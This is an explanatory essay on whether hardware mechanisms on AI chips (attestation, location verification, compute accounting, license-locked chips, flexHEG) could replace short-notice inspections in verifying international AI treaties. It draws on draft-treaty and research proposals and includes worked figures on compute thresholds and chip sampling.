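# Can Hardware-Based Verification of AI Replace Short-Notice Inspections?

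## What short-notice inspections and hardware checks each try to show

Verification lets each side of an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have relied on it for decades, through satellites, declarations of weapons and facilities, and teams of inspectors. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been working out how governments could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence, such as a cap on the size of systems anyone may train or a rule that developers must test powerful models before release. Most of their plans combine two kinds of check. Inspectors can visit the buildings that house AI computers, sometimes at a day's notice. The computers can also carry devices, inside the chips or attached to them, that report where the chips are and what they compute. Good enough devices would spare governments some of the intrusion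 of foreign inspectors, but researchers disagree about how much.

The AI inspection regimes in this literature are proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty with inspection rights in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone, so their draft is stricter than most. Ten months later, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) still discussed such agreements as proposals.

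### Why the checks go through chips

Inspectors cannot yet learn enough from an AI model itself, because the techniques for reading its inner workings are too weak to prove much to a suspicious outsider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore looks at computing power, or "compute", and gives five reasons to build verification on it: (1) advanced AI needs a great deal of it; (2) large clusters of chips are physical and hard to miss; (3) a government can withhold chips from someone but cannot withhold an algorithm that anyone can copy; (4) compute is measurable; and (5) few companies control it, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

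Electricity, data and code look like worse targets for verification than AI hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and code fit on a device small enough to hide anywhere.

Limits on compute are usually set in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A training-compute threshold is a value of that total above which a rule applies. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and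 10^24. That ceiling is low enough that two models anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that they took about four and five times as much compute, respectively.

These totals can be expressed as a number of chips, which an inspector could count, running for a given time. The Nvidia H100, whose capacity is the standard unit (the "H100-equivalent"), performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the draft's baseline number format. At half that speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Five thousand would pass the upper one in under five days.

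The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Baker and colleagues are concerned with a much larger scale, the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would therefore violate the draft treaty but be too small to matter under Baker and colleagues' scheme. People who disagree about whether inspectors are necessary are sometimes thinking of hidden clusters of different sizes.

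Training compute is also only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it because nobody knows how to write a rule that directly separates dangerous AI development from safe development. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report calls it "useful, though imperfect". The proxy also becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 4 × 10^22 in three years, and the size of cluster that poses a concern would shrink in proportion. Scher and colleagues respond by also restricting research into better algorithms. Chips cannot be used to detect that research, so enforcing the restriction would require interviews and whistleblowers.

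### Three questions for any regime

Verification usually starts from declarations, in which states or companies report the large clusters they own and what they ran on them. Baker and colleagues break the checking that follows into parts, which come down to these questions:

- Are the declared uses truthful? A company might report that a cluster spent March answering customers' queries when it spent March training a new model. A truthful report can still describe something forbidden, so the inspecting party (the side that checks compliance) has to test the contents against the rules as well.
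- Is all the work of known chips accounted for? Every line of a declaration can be accurate and the declaration can still leave out a fortnight.
- Are there chips or sites that nobody declared? These could sit in a secret building, in an unlisted hall of a known data center, or in many small places linked by a network.

A regime has to answer all of these questions, because a government that wants to cheat will pick whichever one it expects the other side to answer worst. Suppose the inspecting party would catch 95% of false declarations and 95% of unexplained chip time but only 20% of undeclared clusters. The regime's real detection rate is then about 20%, and more effort on the declarations would barely raise it. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat might commit a small violation under each heading, none large enough to notice. Their remedy is to set the alarm for each at, say, half the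 size of the violation that matters under the agreement.

Careful checks on declared sites reveal little about the rest of a country, as the history of nuclear inspections shows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its original system concentrated on the facilities that countries declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. None of the programs that the system missed produced a bomb, and governments strengthened the rules after Iraq. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system.

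### What the two kinds of inspection are for

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly timed visit to a declared site, and it does not require suspicion of a violation. Inspectors would check whether the site matches its declaration. They would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry, look for signs of tampering, read activity logs, and perhaps install cameras so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed between visits. Routine inspections have ample precedent. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues also describe continuous monitoring, a more intensive version in which inspectors stay at a facility permanently.

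In a challenge inspection, also called a short-notice inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site, whether or not anyone has declared it, because another party demands the visit or a warning sign triggers it. The site may well be a declared data center, if its power use does not match its reported work, but only this kind of inspection can take inspectors into an undeclared warehouse. Baker therefore places challenge inspections among the methods that reach beyond declared facilities. The best-known model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member may request an inspection of any location on another member's territory.

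Inspections happen at short notice because evidence can be moved off the site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors may make at most 20 such visits a year in any one party's territory, and both the accusing state and the inspected state must approve the team. The draft also requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this lets each of them veto inspections of itself, so the right to inspect is much weaker than it first appears.

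Challenge inspections are also meant to influence governments even when none takes place. A government that expects a visit within a day of any credible tip has less reason to build a secret cluster, and less reason to fear that its rival has built one. Scher and colleagues justify challenge inspections largely for this reason. Routine visits give no such reassurance about unlisted sites.

Neither kind of visit lets inspectors observe the chips after they leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how ready the various methods are, rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. This gap matters at declared sites because a large cluster can exceed the draft treaty's upper limit in five days. The main attraction of hardware checks is that they could fill this gap.

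### What hardware would report

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip, or into a secure device attached to it, that reports on or restricts how people use the chip.

An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, software or workload, signed with a secret key stored on the chip. Anyone who can check the signature can rely on the statement without visiting the site, provided nobody has extracted the key or tampered with whatever produces the statement.

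Location verification uses signed messages to establish roughly where a chip is. Trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time its answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means the chip is nearby. This method reveals the chip's region but not its address, which some governments may see as an advantage.

Compute accounting tests whether declared workloads explain nearly all the work that known chips could have done. A thousand H100s running for 30 days supply 720,000 chip-hours. If verified workloads cover 700,000, the missing 20,000 could hide a training run of about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP at half the chips' peak speed. A run that size would need approval under the draft treaty but is far below the level the treaty bans. The accounting depends on evidence that the declared workloads really happened, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspecting party rerun a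 sample of them on computers that both sides trust.

These tools address the three questions unevenly. Attestation mostly helps check whether declarations are truthful, and compute accounting mostly helps check whether known chips did anything else. Location verification can show that a registered chip is no longer where it should be, which helps find undeclared sites if their chips were once registered. A chip that was never registered sends no signals, so these tools can't detect it.

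It is unclear how well any of this would work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts. The most optimistic expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it could not be done.

### What "replace" can mean

Asked whether hardware could replace inspections, two people can answer yes and no without disagreeing, because the word covers at least three claims.

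The mildest claim is that hardware checks would let inspectors visit less often, because the chips would already provide some of the information inspectors used to collect in person. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to have this effect, and it is hard to see why anyone would object if the mechanisms worked even moderately well.

A stronger claim is that inspectors would no longer need to visit declared sites, which would require hardware with better defenses against tampering. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference, but someone has to check for them in person, and Baker and colleagues say that chips protected only in this way would still need random inspections. A tamper-proof device, on which interference fails or destroys the device, might not need them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would begin with continuing physical access to the chips,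 because current chips probably have flaws that their owners could exploit, and would be able to monitor them remotely with confidence once the technology matures.

The strongest claim is that an agreement would not need any right to visit suspected sites. That would be true only if the hardware covered nearly every chip that could contribute to a violation, or if some other method could find and settle the cases it missed without anyone going inside. Scher and colleagues are hopeful about remote monitoring but do not make this claim. Their draft keeps challenge inspections, which they call critical.

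Evidence about whether routine visits are needed may not settle whether challenge inspections are. If a chip reported its workload perfectly, that would be a strong argument for ending visits to the data center where it sits, but a weak argument for giving up the right to enter a building where nobody knows what is running. Similarly, proof that states can hide clusters would justify keeping challenge inspections, but it wouldn't show that inspectors must also tour every declared site twice a year.

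Scher and Thiergart come closest in this literature to the strongest claim when they remark that strong on-chip mechanisms might one day let authorities govern chips without knowing where they are. For example, a chip that cannot run without a license is no more useful in a secret bunker than in a declared data center. If every capable chip worked that way, inspectors would have much less to find in a challenge inspection. But the remark applies only to chips that carry the mechanism, and a state that wanted to cheat would first look for chips without it.

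## The case that hardware could replace short-notice inspections

Nobody in this literature argues outright that governments should give up the right to visit suspected sites at short notice. This section therefore assembles the case from writers who each defend part of it, though most stop short of that conclusion.

Part of the case comes from Scher and Thiergart, who discuss governing chips without locating them, using chips that need an operating license from an international regulator. In 2024 they thought secure enough chips were at least two years away, and they would rely on inspectors and cameras until then.

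*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and power stations need much less enrichment than bombs do. But Hastings-Woodhouse argues that inspectors in a data center would find "no physical traces" that separate permitted computations from forbidden ones. She concludes that verification should monitor computations as they happen, and ideally block the forbidden ones. This is a good argument against relying on visits to declared data centers, where the same chips could run either kind of computation. It is weaker against challenge inspections, because an undeclared hall full of chips is evidence of a violation whatever the chips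 were computing. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the government to study on-site inspections.

The most developed engineering proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. They think that, ideally, a neutral party would inspect everyone and reveal only whether they kept the rules. They doubt that the major powers could agree on such a party, so they propose building this function into the chips. They still list on-site inspections among the methods that could make up for weaknesses in the hardware.

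Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out what a treaty based on these devices would need. Their table of inspections covers chips, data centers, factories and chipmaking equipment, but every visit is random rather than prompted by suspicion. Intelligence agencies would do most of the searching for secret data centers. This is probably the closest published proposal to a regime without challenge inspections, although they don't describe it that way, and an agency that found a secret site would presumably want it inspected.

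### What a chip can prove about itself

All of these proposals rest on attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key, but cannot produce one.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing any part of the software changes the fingerprint. Engineers call this "measuring" the software.
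3. The inspecting party sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, and the chip signs this number together with its measurements.
4. The inspecting party checks the signature against the public key and the measurements against a list of approved software. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out a recording of an old answer.

A successful check shows that a particular chip had loaded particular software when it signed the reply. The inspecting party doesn't need to learn anything else, which is much of the appeal. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mobile networks do something similar when they compare a handset's identity number with a list of stolen phones. Nvidia's H100 already contains a key suitable for signing these replies, although Scher and Thiergart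 doubt that the key is secure against a state that physically possesses the chip.

Attestation cannot show what people do with a chip's output. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips that search a computer system for security flaws. The computation looks the same whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Where the chip is

Location verification uses the same exchange but also times it. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most about 2,000 km there and back, so whatever signed the reply is at most about 1,000 km away. Each landmark therefore places the chip within a circle on the map, and with several landmarks, the chip must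 be where the circles overlap.

A slow reply proves much less than a quick one, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 km, though the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. A chip 50 km from a landmark might therefore appear to be 1,000 km away. It is harder to make a chip seem closer than it is, though a determined state could do so by using faster connections than the inspecting party assumes. To be safe, the inspecting party could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, which no connection can exceed. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km. IAPS warns that under this assumption the test would often fail to confirm that a nearby chip is nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

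Location verification is usually precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method and the number of landmarks. That is enough to detect that a chip has left the country, but not that it has been moved to a secret hall next door. The method also locates the key rather than the chip, so a state could extract the key, copy it to a cheap computer near the landmark, and keep the chip anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and its prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

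Location verification is closer to use than the other tools this case depends on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia is developing a version that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The paper estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, both trivial compared with the price of the chips. Location verification works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a theft in transit until the chip failed to appear at its destination.

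### Accounting for the hours

A chip can do undeclared work even when it is in the right place and running approved software. Compute accounting is supposed to catch this, but it has to be accurate enough.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s. Over 30 days these supply 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. Suppose also that the inspecting party can verify what the chips were doing for all but 3% of that time. The missing 2.16 million chip-hours are equivalent to 3,000 chips working for the whole month. In real training, chips achieve only part of their peak speed, so take 40% of the H100's 989 trillion operations per second:

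2.16 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is three times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The error would have to be under 1% to keep the amount hidden in a month below that threshold. But a developer can save a half-trained model and resume training later, so the error would have to stay below 0.1% to keep the total hidden over a year below it. A treaty that covered only runs above 10^26 FLOP could tolerate an error of 3%, which would hide less than half that amount in a year.

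It is hard to see how anyone could get close to 0.1% from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which sensors count how many hours the chips were active, and the inspecting party then works out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The inspecting party has to estimate it, and Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, so that a cheater cannot pass off hours of undeclared work as inefficiency. But a high estimate penalizes honest owners. A declared run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilization. If the inspecting party assumes 50%, which is also plausible, it will credit the owner with only about 560,000 chip-hours. The other 140,000, or 20% of the total,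 will look suspicious even though the owner used them for the declared run.

Counting operations inside the chip would avoid the estimate. The H100 already has counters that could do this, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so a hostile owner might alter their readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the data link between a whole cluster and the outside world rather than individual chips.

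Even with better counting, some chips will stop reporting. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% each year because of faults. At that rate, a state with 100,000 chips would retire about 450 a year, and the inspecting party would want to confirm that they were really broken. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the authorities pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. Nobody has to enter the owner's building, and a chip in another country probably won't arrive in time. If the owner fails to produce a chip, however, their scheme calls for an investigation or a visit.

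### Chips that stop when a license runs out

Reports from a chip can show that something is wrong, but somebody then has to find out what. A compliance-locked chip removes much of the need to investigate, because it soon stops working, or becomes too slow to be useful, if it cannot prove that its use is permitted.

The usual proposal is offline licensing, which reverses the roles in attestation so that the chip checks the regulator's signature. The chip generates a random number, and the regulator signs a license containing that number and an allowance of time or computation. The chip verifies the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has written into its permanent memory. It then counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero until it receives another license. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator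 because the license is a small file that anyone can carry to it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks the license and controls an essential circuit. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. A cruder version could come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add offline licensing to chips with common security features within a year. It would not be fully secure but might make workarounds unreliable or very expensive.

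The regulator can also attach conditions to each renewal. For example, it could demand a recent proof of location or, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, renew a license only if snapshots of the chip's memory match the work the owner declared. Owners who might otherwise withhold such reports would then have to provide them to keep their chips running.

Suppose a state moves 5,000 locked H100s into a tunnel that satellites cannot find. The chips would stop working once they had used up their licensed allowances. To renew the licenses, the state would have to prove where the chips are and what they have been doing, which would reveal the project. Without renewal, the state could gain at most the computation left on the licenses when the chips disappeared.

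That remainder could be large, and the proposals give little detail on how short a license would need to be. Since 5,000 H100s can pass the draft treaty's limit in under five days, licenses would have to expire faster than that to keep a theft of this size from breaching the limit. With three months left on their licenses, the same chips at half their peak speed could perform almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 19 times the limit. Very short licenses also have a drawback, since a late renewal would shut down legitimate services.

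The rest of the case seems to depend on compliance locking. If chips only send reports, a challenge inspection is one of the few ways to find out what has happened to a chip that stops reporting. With locking, that chip soon stops working, so its location matters much less.

Lawmakers have so far been more interested in mechanisms that report on chips than in ones that restrict their use. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, stresses that the text must not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

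### FlexHEG combines the tools

A flexHEG would perform all of these functions in a single device. In Petrie and colleagues' design, each AI chip, or a group of them, would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a small computer called a guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It could also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and sign statements about what the chip has done.

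If sensors detect an attempt to open or drill into the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, perhaps every three months, and governments could shorten that interval in a crisis.

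Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so a statement about one chip reveals little about the whole training run. The guarantee processors can identify each other and combine their records. Together they could certify that the owner trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about how the model works. They could also certify a test of a model's abilities while keeping the model secret from the tester.

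Governments would have to decide whether the devices only verify behavior or also enforce rules. In a verification-only scheme, owners can use their chips as they like, but other governments can ask for proof and penalize anyone who won't provide it. In an enforcement scheme, the device blocks forbidden computations. Several states would have to sign any change to the rules, so no state could quietly exempt itself. Petrie and colleagues think enforcement would reduce the need to control who gets the chips, since even a rogue owner could not use them to break the rules. This version would also do the most to replace challenge inspections.

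In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider several ways to build such a device: new chips with the mechanism inside, additions to existing chips, and changes to firmware or software alone. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to use ordinary locks, seals and cameras around the servers, with a modified network card acting as the guarantee processor. Such a system would probably not persuade anyone to give up inspections.

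### Why hardware might do better than inspectors

If the devices work as intended, their most obvious advantage over inspectors is that they are always present. Even if inspectors used every challenge inspection the draft treaty allows in one party's territory, they would average one every 18 days, and a large cluster could exceed the treaty's limit between inspections. A chip that reports every hour, or that stops by itself, leaves much less time to do so.

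The speed of detection affects whether an agreement survives, as well as whether cheats are caught. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple game-theoretic model in which two sides decide whether to keep an agreement or race for dominance. They find that the agreement is stable if detection is quick enough that a cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, both sides put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and neither thinks winning would be more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and I would not put much weight on them, but it is plausible that quicker detection makes an agreement more stable.

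 A violation that comes to light in days is worth less to the violator than one that comes to light in months.

Hardware could also expose fewer secrets than inspections. People who check workloads in person may need access to code, which Scher and Thiergart expect could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons in a tense future. Petrie and colleagues add that this much openness might speed up the AI race by passing technology between rivals. A guarantee processor would release only the answer to an agreed question. The advantage is smaller when inspectors only need to see whether a building contains AI chips, since they could do that without reading any code.

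A challenge inspection also requires one government to accuse another, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. An innocent state may refuse the visit because it resents the accusation or has unrelated secrets in the building. A hardware scheme needs no accusation, because every chip reports on the same schedule whether or not anyone suspects its owner.

This last advantage depends on who controls the licenses. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between rules that apply equally to every chip and arrangements that let some party restrict particular chips at its discretion. Under a discretionary arrangement, a regulator that declines to renew a state's licenses in effect accuses and punishes that state at once. That could easily cause a worse dispute than a request to inspect a warehouse.

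Locks can also prevent violations that inspectors could only discover. Petrie and colleagues think this matters most where the threat of punishment fails, either because a terrorist group does not care about it or because a powerful state can resist it. If inspectors catch a great power cheating, other governments still have to decide what to do about it, whereas a locked chip does not depend on their willingness to act.

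### What would have to be true

Aarne and Petrie consider what it would take to run a flexHEG system without even a registry of chips, in which case nobody would know where to send routine inspectors. They give these conditions:

- Every device is perfectly tamper-proof and permanently disables itself if anyone interferes with it.
- The devices can always block violations, so governments never need to identify and punish a violator.
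- Nobody is worried about violations on chips that lack the mechanism.

They think the world might eventually meet these conditions, but very probably would not when governments first came to rely on the devices. A treaty could give up either challenge inspections or the registry without giving up the other. Still, much the same conditions apply to both, because a challenge inspection is mainly useful for finding chips that someone has tampered with or that were never in the system.

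Near-universal coverage is the most demanding requirement, and the advocates' best answer is to start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, compared with tens of thousands of data centers of all kinds. Aarne and Petrie would place cameras and representatives of each major bloc in the factories that make flexHEG devices, and would test about one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 5,000 devices, the chance would exceed 99%. Compromising enough chips for a large training run would therefore be risky, provided that the tests can identify a compromised device. Sampling would protect less well against the theft of a finished model, since a single compromised device might be enough. This approach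 still requires inspectors, but they would go to known factories instead of suspected sites.

Factory controls don't cover chips that already exist. For those, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, then recalling some older chips to add the mechanism. They concede that governments could not prove that no secret state data center exists, though they expect the unaccounted-for computing power to be small. A state with its own factories could also leave the scheme and start making chips without locks.

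The keys have to stay secret even from a state that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory, which is a much harsher test than most commercial security faces. A state could use a stolen chip key to forge reports. Theft of the regulator's key would be worse, because the state could then issue its own licenses.

The errors that remain must also be small when added together. Under a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a state might try to exceed the limit in a month, running its chips at 40% of peak speed. An accounting error of 0.5% at a declared site with 100,000 H100s would give the state about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand diverted chips with five days left on their licenses would add 1.7 × 10^23, and 300 unregistered H100s would add 3.1 × 10^23. The total is roughly 10^24 FLOP, if the state can make these scattered chips work together. The diverted chips would stop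 when their licenses expired, and better accounting might close the gap at the declared site. The unregistered chips would keep running, and in a year they alone could perform 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

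## The case that inspections can stand in for trusted hardware

Chips that could enforce a treaty against their owners do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments need not wait for them, because physical access to data centers "can often substitute" for the missing technology. An inspector who can read a chip's serial number and see where its cables go has less need for a chip that can report those facts itself.

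People who make this case assume they are dealing with a government that might spend billions of dollars getting around the rules. Hardware that could withstand that is years away. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips carry the mechanism. It also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

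Scher and Thiergart's own estimates, from November 2024, show a similar pattern:

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips in person | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored fences and gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Location verification by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
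| Chips that destroy themselves if opened | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG monitoring of workloads | Medium | 2–5 years |

These are rough guesses, and location verification has advanced since then. The measures at the top of the table mostly need people, paperwork and ordinary security equipment, along with permission to enter. According to MIRI's summary, in-person inspections could start almost immediately with current technology, but would require a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote checks.

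### A scheme that needs no new chips

In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, each country first declares which data centers house AI chips. The operators record each chip's owner and location in a registry and update it after every sale. Inspectors then visit the declared data centers, count the chips and check a random sample against the registry.

The scheme tracks chips rather than buildings because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A state could divide a forbidden run among data centers that each look too small to matter. Missing chips are very hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance, so most of the effort goes into keeping track of them.

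Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust" because a state could remove a real H100 and leave something cheaper with the same number on it. They would prefer an identifier that is hard to copy, such as a secret key or a physical quirk of the chip, and they think a robust version would take one to three years. Until then, inspectors could presumably run a timed calculation on a suspect chip, which a much slower substitute would fail.

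An owner could remove chips between occasional visits, so the scheme adds cameras and perimeter control. Inspectors would jointly monitor the gates and check what goes in and out. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh large vehicles as they left and x-ray some of them. Inside a data center, cameras would point at the chips so inspectors could see anyone removing, swapping or rewiring them. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would probably install their own cameras rather than use the operator's.

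An owner might also sneak undeclared chips into a declared hall, where their heat and noise would attract no attention. Inspectors might detect them by comparing the building's metered electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, so 5,000 extra chips would add about 6.5 megawatts, or 5%. The comparison is much less reliable if the building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

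Inspections are easier when there are fewer buildings to inspect. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of monitored data centers. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Tracking of new chips would begin at the factory, and companies would document each transfer until the chip reached a monitored data center. Older chips would be harder to track, because millions of AI chips already existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of where those chips were. They would rely on laws, self-reporting and the small number of manufacturers to locate a large share of these older chips.

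Physical access can also make mediocre hardware more useful. Scher and Thiergart think an operating license added to today's chips by a firmware update is very unlikely to withstand attack by a state. The same license might be effective if cameras monitored the chips for tampering.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to have a good chance of noticing that some are gone. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, and inspectors pick *n* entries from the registry at random and ask to see those chips, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

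1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose 1% of the chips are missing. Each check then has a 99% chance of finding the chip where it should be. The chance that all 300 checks find their chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

For a large cluster, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. The same 300 checks would do for 10,000 chips or a million. But a missing 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s, running at half their peak speed, could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days. Their figure assumes a less precise number format, in which an H100 works twice as fast as in the treaty's baseline format, and the treaty would count those operations in full. For a treaty, the number of missing chips matters, not the percentage. To have a 95% chance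 of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from a million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

The draft treaty's 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters is even harder to enforce by sampling. If 17 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check roughly one chip in six to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. Sampling therefore works well against large diversions but not against small thefts, which have to be caught as the chips leave the site.

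The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize a fake. If the owner replaces every missing chip with a dummy and inspectors spot only half of the dummies, the effective value of *f* falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks succeed only 78% of the time. Inspectors should choose which chips to check after arriving, since an owner who knew the list in advance could make sure that those chips were there. Visits to neighboring sites may also have to coincide, since the owner could otherwise truck the same chips from one to the other.

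Repeated visits make detection more likely, if the parties can tolerate the delay. Inspectors who checked only 60 chips a month would have a 45% chance of noticing a 1% gap on the first visit and an 84% chance within three visits.

### How the draft treaty would use inspectors

Scher and colleagues turn much of this scheme into treaty text. Every government would have 120 days to find all the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips, including their serial numbers and how they are connected, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by saying they had failed.

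A separate timetable in the draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the limit fastest. Monitoring would cover clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Covering clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. This is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the treaty itself, but the slower timetable seems more realistic for clusters that small.

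Monitoring of new chips would start in the factories that make the processors and their memory. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap annual production to prevent any government from building up a large stock and then withdrawing from the treaty.

The draft would subject declared sites to "continuous on-site verification". It lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, reruns of declared work, and on-chip mechanisms, so Scher and colleagues are not opposed to hardware checks. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve each run in writing before it could start. They could review the code but could not take any storage devices away.

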